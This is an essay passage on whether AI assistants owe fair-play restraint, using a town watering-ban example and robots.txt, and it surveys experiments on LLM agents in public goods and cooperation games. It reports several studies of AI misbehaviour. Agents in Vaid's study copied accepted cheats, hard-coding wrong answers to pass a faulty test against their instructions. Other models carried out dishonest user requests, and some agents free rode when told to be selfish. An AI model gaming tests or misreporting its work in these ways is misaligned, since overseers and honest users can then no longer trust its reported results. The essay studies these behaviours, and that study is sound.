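In these experiments, people knew whether their partner was a machine. In ordinary life, they often have to guess whether other people are relying on one. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) studied this with 241 participants from the University of Bonn's subject pool, who played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 coins to everyone in the group, so a player lost 0.6 coins by contributing one, but the group as a whole gained.

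The study mainly compared two sets of people who were not allowed to use AI themselves. Those who knew that nobody else in their group could use it either contributed 9.53 tokens on average. Those who knew that some members of their group might use it contributed 7.39, about 22 per cent less, and felt less close to those members.

The second set expected others to contribute slightly less, 7.28 tokens instead of 7.79, a difference that was not statistically significant. The amount they thought other people would consider appropriate fell more, from 8.64 tokens to 6.61.

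This doesn't show that people owe less to those who use AI. Someone who contributes ten tokens on a chatbot's advice gives up just as much as someone who contributes ten without advice. The players made these choices without seeing what the others had given, so they weren't knowingly taking advantage of anyone. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked what they would do for each amount the others might contribute, most people in both sets gave more as the others gave more, though the second set responded somewhat less strongly.

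The players had good reason to be unsure what effect AI advice would have. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. So knowing that someone has consulted an AI system is little help in predicting what they will do, unless one also knows which system they used.

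### What an assistant can find out about others' restraint

Maya's assistant faces a similar uncertainty about the other gardens. Simmons and Tosi think she is bound only if she knows that a scheme provides the benefit, and on any view, some people must actually be holding back. A sprinkler that is off doesn't prove that anyone is complying, because the assistant that controls it may have broken down. A working assistant could send a message that it is complying, but one that wasn't complying could easily send the same message. A developer's published rule that all its assistants obey local water bans would be better evidence, especially if outsiders had tested it, and it would cover hundreds of gardens.

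Maya's assistant doesn't need to know why any particular sprinkler is off. Suppose a meter shows 60 sprinklers running in other gardens, so 939 other households are not watering. The pressure would fail if 441 of them joined in. If at least that many would like to water but are holding back for the sake of the pressure, their restraint is keeping it up, and Maya benefits. The assistant therefore has to judge only whether about 47 per cent of the households that aren't watering are holding back for this reason. On the indirect route, it doesn't matter how many of these households use assistants, or whether those assistants have interests.

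If the assistant can't tell even that much, it should first try to find out, since reading the council's website or asking Maya is easy. If it is still unsure, it has more reason to hold back than to water. Watering when hundreds of people are holding back would help Maya treat all of them unfairly, while holding back when nobody else is would lose her only one evening's watering, worth 1 to her, and she could water the next day. The reason to hold back is weaker if a delay would kill new turf.

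Doubt could also spread. The Bonn players gave less just because others might be using AI. If assistants took every doubt about the others as permission to water, so many might start watering that the pressure would fail, even in a town where every household had been willing to hold back. But Maya owes her neighbours nothing if the meter shows 600 sprinklers running night after night.

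## Do AI agents do their part when others do?

In laboratory games, many people contribute as long as others do and otherwise free ride. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, cite studies of such "conditional cooperators" going back to the 1970s, and most of Atella-Suri and Kube's players in Bonn behaved the same way. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that people in public goods games put in 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens in early rounds and less as the game goes on. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports that when two people repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma and know which round is the last, only about 10 to 20 per cent cooperate in that round.

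A scheme can fail even when people do what they think is fair. Malthouse and colleagues put 240 people into groups of four, each with two richer and two poorer players. Each group had to raise a target sum, or its members risked losing whatever they had kept. If everyone had given what the players judged fair, the groups would have missed the target.

So an AI agent that sometimes free rides isn't doing anything unusual. Its reasons for cooperating matter more. It may hold back because free riding would harm it later, for example if the others retaliated or the resource ran out. Or it may hold back even though free riding would go unnoticed and do it no harm, as the duty of fair play requires of the 50 households. Most experiments on AI agents test the first kind of cooperation. The points in them also usually benefit nobody, so the results show how models behave, not whether they have breached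 a duty.

### Where holding back pays

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

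Most of the fifteen language models ruined the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. That share fell to 33 per cent when a newcomer, told to care only about its own profit, joined four established agents.

Even a selfish agent has reason to leave some fish in the lake, so these failures may show poor foresight more than unfairness. Piatti and colleagues think most models couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer. Salomon uses that question to accuse free riders of making exceptions of themselves, but here it also gives the agents a forecast of the consequences. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the prompt as a line telling an agent what would happen to the resource if every agent took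 what it was about to take, and leaves it out because it would give the agents the reasoning they were supposed to do themselves. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that fairness motivated the agents.

*Kant-Q* (2026) builds the question into the learning process instead. Its agents are simple learning programs, not language models, and they learn a single action for all five to take. Each catches 120 tons over the year. Programs that learn from the team's total catch also keep the fish from running out, but they average 113 tons and divide the catch unequally. The Kant-Q agents can't free ride, because each can act only as the others do, so their equal catches don't show that they resisted temptation.

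AI agents that foresee a collapse don't always prevent it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a GovSim fishery could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. They wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those laws down. Longer reasoning helped somewhat.

In an earlier experiment, reasoning seemed to have the opposite effect. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent got 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied the pot by 1.6. Agents could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the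 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the game was based on. Agents running OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, contributed 5.4. They gave five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of their decisions. Their stated reason was that without sanctions they could maximise their payoff by contributing nothing.

The results were less consistent than the title suggests. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave more tokens at higher reasoning settings (9.3 on low, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high), though the last figure comes from a single run.

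Newer models free ride, with or without reasoning, when told to pursue their own interests. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to each maximise their own points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. When the models played once and nothing enforced cooperation, all the recent ones defected almost every time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

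Tewolde and colleagues then added rules under which an agent could gain by cooperating. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule added to the games | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with the partner's record and the records of that partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with only the partner's own record | 0.32 |
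| The same partner for many rounds | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts that make players pay one another for certain moves | 0.80 |

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, average payoffs under the last three rules rose to nearly 1. This is encouraging for anyone designing a marketplace for AI agents, but it is little evidence of fair play, because the models mostly justified cooperating by their own payoffs. A town with heavy enough fines for evening watering could likewise stop households that have no sense of fairness from watering. When partners changed every round, the models even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A human conditional cooperator would probably do the reverse.

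### Where free riding costs nothing

In the last round of a repeated game, players can defect without fear of retaliation. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and told them how many rounds each game would last. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine, but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

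Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as a value in its own right, though the model may just not have been inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. The 57 per cent figure may also understate how steady its cooperation was. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected. It played only against fixed strategies, some of which always defect. At those rates, it would cooperate about 57 per cent of the time in any round if six in ten partners had cooperated in the round before. This pattern of responding to a partner's last move is close to the form of Hart's principle, on which people owe restraint to those who have already shown it.

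This is still not quite the case we need, because defecting in round ten costs the partner points, which harms them even though they can't retaliate. The behaviour may also change with different instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about as often as Opus 4.6 in Affonso's games, where the prompt contained only the rules, the history and the question. But it was one of the models that defected when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points and let it play only once.

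*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing free riding that nobody would notice. Ten agents, running GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, played a public goods game for ten rounds. They saw what each agent had given in the public version, but only the group's average in the anonymous version. Contributions started at around 55 per cent of an agent's wealth and tended to fall by about three percentage points a round. Making contributions public cancelled that decline.

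In some groups, Hu and colleagues included one or two programs that always gave everything. This also stopped the decline, but the other agents gave less relative to what they expected from the group, as if they were relying on the generous programs. When contributions were public and there were two such programs, however, GPT-4.1 gave more than it expected others to give. Each agent then played one more round with nine strangers, and having played with the generous programs no longer made any difference. The agents seem to have adjusted to being watched and to having generous partners without forming a lasting habit. Free riders in the anonymous game couldn't be identified, but they still hurt the other players, since each token they kept out of the pot meant 0.3 fewer tokens for every player.

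In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) created a situation where one agent's contribution wasn't needed. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. An equal share of the target is 20 units. In one version, five scripted partners always give 4, so the pool reaches 120 after six rounds even if the sixth player gives nothing. The table shows what five models gave as the sixth player.

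| Model | Units given before the pool was safe | Units given afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 16.2 |

Fair play doesn't require the units in the last column, because the tank is already full by then. The middle column is more informative. Gemini gave its usual 2 a round until the pool was safe, then stopped. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less than a quarter of an equal share in total and relied on its partners to sustain the scheme, much as Maya does.

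Another test gives reason to doubt that the other four models are fairer than Luna. Huynh and colleagues also ran the game with six copies of the same model and no risk of catastrophe, so that contributing protected nobody. Luna gave nothing, while the other four gave between 18 and 37 units each, about as much as at any other level of risk. These four may only be following a habit, even when their contributions do some good. Luna, the only model that held back when contributing was pointless, also free rode most on generous partners.

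A group that gives only just enough to reach its target depends heavily on each member. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each giving exactly its share, always reached the target. When a copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the final round.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game with almost the same structure as the town. Everyone gets 2 if at least half the players hold back, and any player who doesn't hold back gets another 1. Players learn only how many others held back in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies in advance, some after being told to be selfish and others after being told to care about the group. When tested against every possible history in a four-player version,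 the group-minded strategies held back 70 to 91 per cent of the time and the selfish ones 19 to 24 per cent.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever kind of assistant earned more. In groups of 64, only 9 per cent of users ended up with group-minded assistants. The population scored 23 per cent on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best. By my calculation, it would have scored 24 per cent if nobody had ever held back. With groups of four, it scored 57 per cent. The simulation shows that large groups do little to discourage free riding, but it isn't a forecast, because real users don't choose assistants on payoffs alone.

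The table compares these experiments with Maya's evening, when nobody need know that her sprinkler is running, nobody retaliates, and the pressure holds anyway.

| Experiment | Do others learn who free rode? | Can they respond? | Can the group manage without one agent's part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piatti and colleagues, shared lake | Yes | Yes | Not if the others take their full shares |
| Tewolde and colleagues, same partner | Yes | Yes | No |
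| Affonso, last round | Yes | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues, anonymous version | No, they see an average | Only by giving less themselves | Yes, but everyone gets less |
| Willis and colleagues, threshold game | No, they see a total | Only by changing what they do themselves | Usually |
| Huynh and colleagues, generous partners | Yes | No, they follow a script | Yes |

The last three test something like doing one's part when free riding would be safe. Willis and colleagues' game is the closest match to the town, but its agents had instructions to be selfish or group-minded, so it can't show what they would have done without those instructions.

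### How one accepted cheat spreads

The households in the town can see one another's lawns, so if one waters its lawn and goes unpunished, others may conclude that they can too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on what AI agents do when they see another agent break a rule and get away with it. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent.

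Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it, while a dishonest one wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

This resembles a scheme of restraint, though it isn't a public goods game. An "accepted" label is useful only because most of the code that earns it works. An agent that gets the label by cheating takes advantage of honest agents, roughly as someone with a forged ticket takes advantage of passengers who pay.

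Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Other models differed considerably. In a later experiment, including one cheat that had been accepted in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat.

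Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. One sentence saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, even though they had no teammate to copy. The share of agents that copied a cheat also fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. But the record also shows agents a method that works, and permission can't explain why many copied cheats that had been rejected. After an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

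These agents are unusual conditional cooperators because they follow the worst example they can see rather than the majority. On the account of fair play given so far, one household running its sprinkler doesn't release anyone from the duty to hold back while 949 others are doing so. Seeing others lose out by following the rule didn't make the agents more honest either. In one experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that six teammates' honest code had failed the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Perhaps the failures only taught them that honest code wouldn't pass.

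Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating was 12 per cent after three rounds.

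Warnings worked much better when the system had not yet approved the cheat. In a smaller experiment, 20 per cent of warned agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled as accepted. So a town whose assistants share notes would do well to correct the first sprinkler violation that goes unfined before the other assistants read about it.

The habit of cheating didn't always last. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. In the big networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

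### When the user wants the advantage

Vaid's agents broke a rule in their own instructions, but a user may also ask an agent for something improper. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Köbis and colleagues examined what happens when people delegate dishonest acts to machines. Affonso reports that delegation increases dishonesty and that language models complied with dishonest requests 79 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for human agents. Newer models responded less than older ones to attempts to correct this.

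Dishonesty and free riding are different wrongs, but they often go together. For example, Maya might ask her AI assistant to send the council a letter falsely claiming that she has just laid new turf. Based on these figures, a human helper would more likely than not refuse, while an AI assistant would usually send the letter.

Users can usually get an AI agent to free ride without lying to it, just by telling it what matters. The models Willis and colleagues tested restrained themselves far less often when asked to be selfish. Huynh and colleagues added a line to their game saying that only the player's own cash mattered. When there was no risk, this cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions from 18 units to almost nothing. When the risk was 90 per cent, it still gave its full share of 20, which was also in its own interest if the others gave theirs.

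### Websites' requests to automated visitors

AI agents already encounter requests for restraint outside the laboratory. Many websites have a small text file, robots.txt, that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch and sometimes how often. The file is only a request, so a program can usually ignore it and fetch the pages anyway. Restraint can matter a great deal to a small site. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) that accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline when the crawlers' operators were competing to download training data for language models.

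The philosophers discussed here don't write about robots.txt, so applying their conditions to it extends their arguments, and whether the conditions are met depends on the request in the file. Suppose the owner of a small site uses the file to ask every crawler to wait ten seconds between pages. If most of them wait, the site stays up for all of them, and a crawler that doesn't wait gets its pages sooner because the others do. This is like the developers' limit on checking the water company's website, except that the operators haven't made an agreement with each other. It still fits Hart's description, because there is a rule and some operators have limited themselves by it. It also meets most of Rawls's conditions, including acceptance, since the crawler goes to fetch the pages. The site's owner may also have a complaint, but of a different kind from that of the operators who wait.

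A file that bars every AI crawler from a page is harder to see as a cooperative scheme. The crawlers that obey it don't benefit from one another's restraint, because none of them gets the page. A crawler that ignores the file may wrong the page's owner, but it isn't free riding on the other crawlers, at least for that page.

A site's robots.txt file could be part of a larger scheme that keeps the web open. If owners leave their sites open only because most crawlers respect their wishes, a crawler that ignores the file benefits from openness that the others help to preserve. Arneson's reply about the honour system on trains has the same form. The argument requires owners to respond to how crawlers behave, for instance by putting pages behind a login when too many ignore the file. Counting how many crawlers comply wouldn't show that owners respond this way, and some crawlers may stay away only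 because they have no use for the page.

The file may also be unfair. If a site lets in one company's crawler and shuts out its rivals' crawlers, the rivals bear the whole burden. On Rawls's and Arneson's conditions, the rivals would then have no duty of fair play to obey the file, although the site's owner might still be entitled to exclude them.

People often argue that robots.txt doesn't apply when an assistant fetches a page at its user's request. On this view, the file is meant for programs that roam a site on their own, and an assistant may open a page for its user if the user may open it in a browser. This is persuasive for a single page, if assistants inherit both their users' permissions and their limits.

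The argument that a site's crawler rules don't apply to an assistant acting for a user is less persuasive when the assistant opens 200 pages in a minute to answer one question. A reader's permission covers roughly what a reader would do. A thousand assistants acting for users can also overload a small site's server as easily as one crawler can. If the site's owner names assistants in its robots.txt file and asks them to wait ten seconds between requests, the developer can no longer say that the rule was meant for someone else.

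## What should an assistant do when its user would gain from free riding?

Maya's assistant can find the town's ban on evening watering in the council's records, just as an assistant that fetches web pages can read a site's request to wait between visits. Suppose she has asked it only for green grass, and it finds the ban and sees on the meter that about 50 sprinklers are running. Watering at seven would help her lawn and wouldn't affect anyone's shower. If the argument so far is right, Maya owes it to her neighbours to leave the sprinkler off, and the same limit applies to the assistant. But the assistant may have misjudged the ban, and Maya may not want her own software to supervise her.

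### Four ways to handle Maya's lawn

The assistant could comply, comply after telling her about the ban, comply only on her explicit instruction, or refuse.

| Response | Maya has asked only for green grass | She knows about the ban and asks for watering at seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | It waters at seven | It waters at seven |
| Comply after telling her | It tells her about the ban, then waters unless she objects | It waters at seven |
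| Comply only on explicit instruction | It leaves the sprinkler off in the evening | It waters at seven |
| Refuse | It leaves the sprinkler off in the evening | It tells her that it won't water then |

The best case for simply watering is that Maya is an adult, the garden is hers, and nobody gets a worse shower. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a more general argument. (The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave.) If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. For example, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first asking the user to justify the business, so it would seem odd for an assistant to object to watering a lawn.

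But the founder of a tobacco company isn't relying on other people not to found one. Maya also never asked for evening watering. The assistant chose the hour without telling her, which took the decision away from the one person who owes the neighbours anything. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". Maya's choice of grass is within her purview, but whether she may ignore a rule that 950 other households are keeping is partly their business.

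Telling Maya first avoids the silence. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how GPT should handle choices that a user might regret. GPT can raise consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would decide as their decision. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one of the new examples, an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. A rule that Maya may not know about seems a similar reason to check with her.

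Yet on Simmons's view, Maya owes nothing until she knows about the scheme. If the assistant tells her and then waters anyway, it is therefore helping her breach a duty she didn't have before. The message helps the neighbours only if it might change the seven o'clock watering, and otherwise it mainly protects the developer from blame.

The assistant can also end up moralising. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, or to check in more often than a simple task requires, and a nightly reminder about the neighbours would do both. A single message is enough. The assistant could tell Maya, without judging her character, that the town bans evening watering and that the sprinkler will run at five in the morning instead.

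Waiting for an explicit instruction to free ride goes further, because it makes restraint the default. OpenAI already has defaults that its models may drop only if the user asks outright. The models may drop others, such as tone, when the context suggests that the user would like something else. Askell and colleagues likewise hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what someone has told it to do. They think a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does it on the client's orders. A default of restraint should also preserve most of the scheme, since many people never change a setting.

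This arrangement is weak because Maya can't give the assistant a permission she doesn't have. A gardener who says "I'll water only if you tell me to" makes it clear who is to blame, but the watering is just as unfair. The arrangement also rewards people who are willing to ask. Priya wants greener grass as much as Maya does but goes without because she is less pushy or doesn't know that the assistant would give in.

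Refusing takes the neighbours' claim most seriously, and it lets them rely on what every copy of the assistant will do. One objection is that nobody appointed the assistant to enforce the ban. Nozick and Cullity both distinguish whether someone acts wrongly from who may stop them. But an assistant that declines to water isn't stopping Maya if she can walk to the tap and do it herself. If the tap opens only through the assistant, refusing does stop her. A developer that wants its assistant to be able to refuse should therefore leave users a way to do the job by hand.

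An assistant that refuses should also do so openly. Askell and colleagues want Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which doesn't have to give its reasons but mustn't deliberately do a worse job while implying that it did its best. Running the sprinkler for two minutes and reporting that the lawn is fully watered would be dishonest, even for a good cause. They also warn against assuming that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. Here the assistant can refuse to water during one hour of the day and still do most of what Maya wanted, by watering before breakfast, suggesting a grass with deeper roots, or asking the council for one of the spare places.

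Leaving the sprinkler off by default and telling Maya once seems right whatever the assistant does if she insists. What it should do then depends on her reason. If she says that her new turf will die, or that the council lifted the ban last week, the assistant can usually take her word for it. As Askell and colleagues point out, someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result. But if she says that she knows about the ban, thinks it fair, and wants a greener lawn than Tom's, the assistant should decline, because she has expressed only a wish for an advantage and no judgement it could defer to. The wrong is minor, but so is the burden on Maya of being refused, which is 1 for the evening, and less if the lawn does nearly as well on morning water.

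### If the ban might be unfair

An assistant can easily check whether the rule covers every household and whether residents could vote on it. It will have more trouble learning things that won't be on the council's website, such as the smaller benefit that houses at the top of the hill get from the ban.

An assistant can also err by treating every notice as a fair scheme, which makes its user easy to exploit. Suppose the golf club asks residents to stop evening watering to leave more water for its greens. Residents who obey would sacrifice for the club and get nothing back, so Maya wouldn't owe anyone her restraint. Before holding back on grounds of fair play, the assistant needs some evidence that other people's restraint produces a benefit and that Maya shares in it.

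An assistant can also do harm by finding schemes unfair too readily, and it is always at risk of this because it hears only Maya's side. Newey's point about self-serving bias applies to her account of the ban, and an assistant that tries to please her may add to the bias. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asks its models not to tell people what they want to hear, but it also admits that the models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

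When many people rely on the same assistant, its mistakes also affect them all at once. Suppose 600 families each judge the ban for themselves, and one in ten wrongly decides that it is unfair. About 60 sprinklers come on, and the water pressure holds. Now suppose all 600 leave the judgement to one model, which has a one in ten chance of making the same mistake. The average number of sprinklers is still 60, but there is a nine in ten chance that none come on and a one in ten chance that all 600 do, leaving the pressure too low for anyone to have a good shower.

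The assistant shouldn't break the watering ban just because it judges the ban unfair. It can tell Maya its concerns and help her write a letter of objection to the council. The case is different if the ban is clearly abusive, for example if it applies only to households that voted against the mayor. The assistant doesn't need a subtle theory of fairness to see that those households owe no share of the restraint.

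### Six hundred households and one model

Suppose the assistant serves 600 of the 1,000 households, including the 50 that already water, and the other 400 hold back. If it lets all its users water, 600 sprinklers run, which is over the limit of 500, and the pressure fails. No household could have prevented this alone. If Maya turns her sprinkler off, 599 are still running, so her lawn goes dry and her shower is still weak. Restoring the pressure would take 100 households acting together.

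The developer, by contrast, chooses a policy for how every copy of the model responds to this kind of situation. The table compares four policies, with good pressure again worth 10 and an evening's watering worth 1.

| Policy | Sprinklers running | Average for its 600 users | Average for the other 400 | Total for the town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 600 users hold back | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |
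| All 600 users water | 600 | 1 | 0 | 600 |
| 500 of its users water each evening, in turn | 500 | 10.83 | 10 | 10,500 |
| All 1,000 households take turns | 500 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10,500 |

Switching from the second policy to the first is worth 9,400 a night to the town. The duty not to harm people therefore rules out the second policy, and Nefsky's objection to useless acts doesn't apply.

Askell and colleagues use similar reasoning. They ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending it the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Their example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people asking are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should probably answer. It should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people, and grant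 others even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little harm.

In those examples the danger comes from a few bad senders among many harmless ones, but all 600 of the people who ask for a green lawn are harmless, and the damage comes from giving them all the same answer. So the exercise needs another step, asking what happens if everyone who sends the message gets this reply. Askell and colleagues do this for another subject. They worry that if Claude nudged people towards its own opinions, it could affect society far more than one person doing the same, because it talks to so many people.

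Scale does not change the fairness argument. The last two policies in the table produce the same total, and the pressure holds under both. They differ only in who gets to water. Under the third, the 400 households without the assistant hold back every evening while its users take all the places. A developer that cared only about avoiding harm would have no reason to prefer the fourth, but the 400 have the same complaint against the third that the 950 households had against the 50.

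The argument from scale also doesn't apply to a smaller developer. If the assistant served only 300 households and let them all water, the pressure would hold and the town's total would rise from 10,000 to 10,300. Only fairness counts against that policy. Scale doesn't add to what Maya owes either. She doesn't choose the policy, and her reason to hold back is the same whether one model waters most of the gardens in town or each family has its own gardener.

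### An assistant that works only for Maya

Some people will say that this divides the assistant's loyalties. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue that if the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce also control people's AI agents, the agents will deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They want users to control their own agents, and they want those agents to protect users' autonomy and choice.

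One can extend their argument into an objection to restrained assistants. Most of the deals Maya makes online are with companies that have thousands of lawyers and engineers, so she needs at least one party wholly on her side. If an assistant may hold back for the sake of others, its developer can disguise its own interests as theirs. The assistant might decline to use a discount code because that would be "unfair to other customers", when the real beneficiary is a shop that advertises with the developer. Maya couldn't easily tell this excuse from a real concern for fairness. A simple rule of loyalty to the user is easier to check, and a user who can't trust her assistant will tell it less and get less help from it.

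This is the strongest case for complying, and a defender of fair play has to accept much of it. Most requests for restraint that Maya meets online don't come from people who share a burden with her. A shop that asks customers not to compare prices and a streaming service that asks subscribers not to cancel are both asking for favours, and her assistant can ignore them. Askell and colleagues have a related worry about their own company, and don't want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when it decides how to help people.

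The argument doesn't show that an advocate may do for Maya what she may not do for herself. The people she would be free riding on are neighbours with dry lawns, and the platform has no stake in the matter. A good human advocate would argue her case at the town meeting but wouldn't sneak out at seven to turn on the tap. To answer the worry about hidden interests, a developer can publish the conditions under which its assistant holds back. For example, it might require that other people are really making the sacrifice, that the user shares in the benefit, and that the developer gains nothing from the user's restraint. Outsiders could test such a rule, though less easily than a rule of pure loyalty.

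Loyalty to 600 users also requires a different policy from loyalty to one. If the assistant does what is best for each user separately, it waters every lawn, and each user gets 1. If it watered none, each would get 10. As a group, users who wanted an assistant to serve their interests would choose the policy that lets 500 of them water in turn, which gives them an average of 10.83. An assistant that is loyal to its users as a group therefore avoids wrecking the showers, but it still takes every spare place from the 400.

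Users of a restrained assistant may feel cheated when a rival's users get 11. As long as the pressure holds, the difference of 1 is the burden that everybody in the scheme accepted, and Maya can't complain that her assistant has made her bear her own share. The more serious problem is that customers may leave for the rival, as users tended to do in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. The considerate developer would then have no users left to restrain.

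A developer's position depends on how many rivals it has. Suppose three developers serve 300 households each, and each developer either keeps all its users' sprinklers off or lets them all run. The remaining 100 households always keep theirs off.

| Other developers that let their users water | Each user gets, if this one holds them back | Each user gets, if this one lets them water |
| --- | --- | --- |
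| Neither | 10 | 11 |
| One | 10 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

This is the town's original table with three players instead of 1,000. Holding back is again the better choice if the chance of being in the middle row is more than one in ten. Landing in that row was very unlikely for a single household, but it is quite likely for one of three developers, so even a developer that cares only about its users may have good reason to hold back. If dozens of developers shared the market, the middle row would become rare again, and each developer would face the same choice as a household.

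If both rivals already let their users water, 600 sprinklers run every night, and a developer that holds back leaves its users with dry lawns and bad showers. It owes the neighbours nothing, because nobody's restraint is producing any benefit. It could still tell the other two that it will hold its users back if one of them does the same, since restraint by two of the three developers would be enough to produce the benefit.

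### Taking turns with the spare evenings

Assistants would be good at sharing out the 500 places. A thousand families would struggle to keep to a complicated timetable, but their assistants could easily follow one, swap evenings when a family has guests, and put the families with new turf first.

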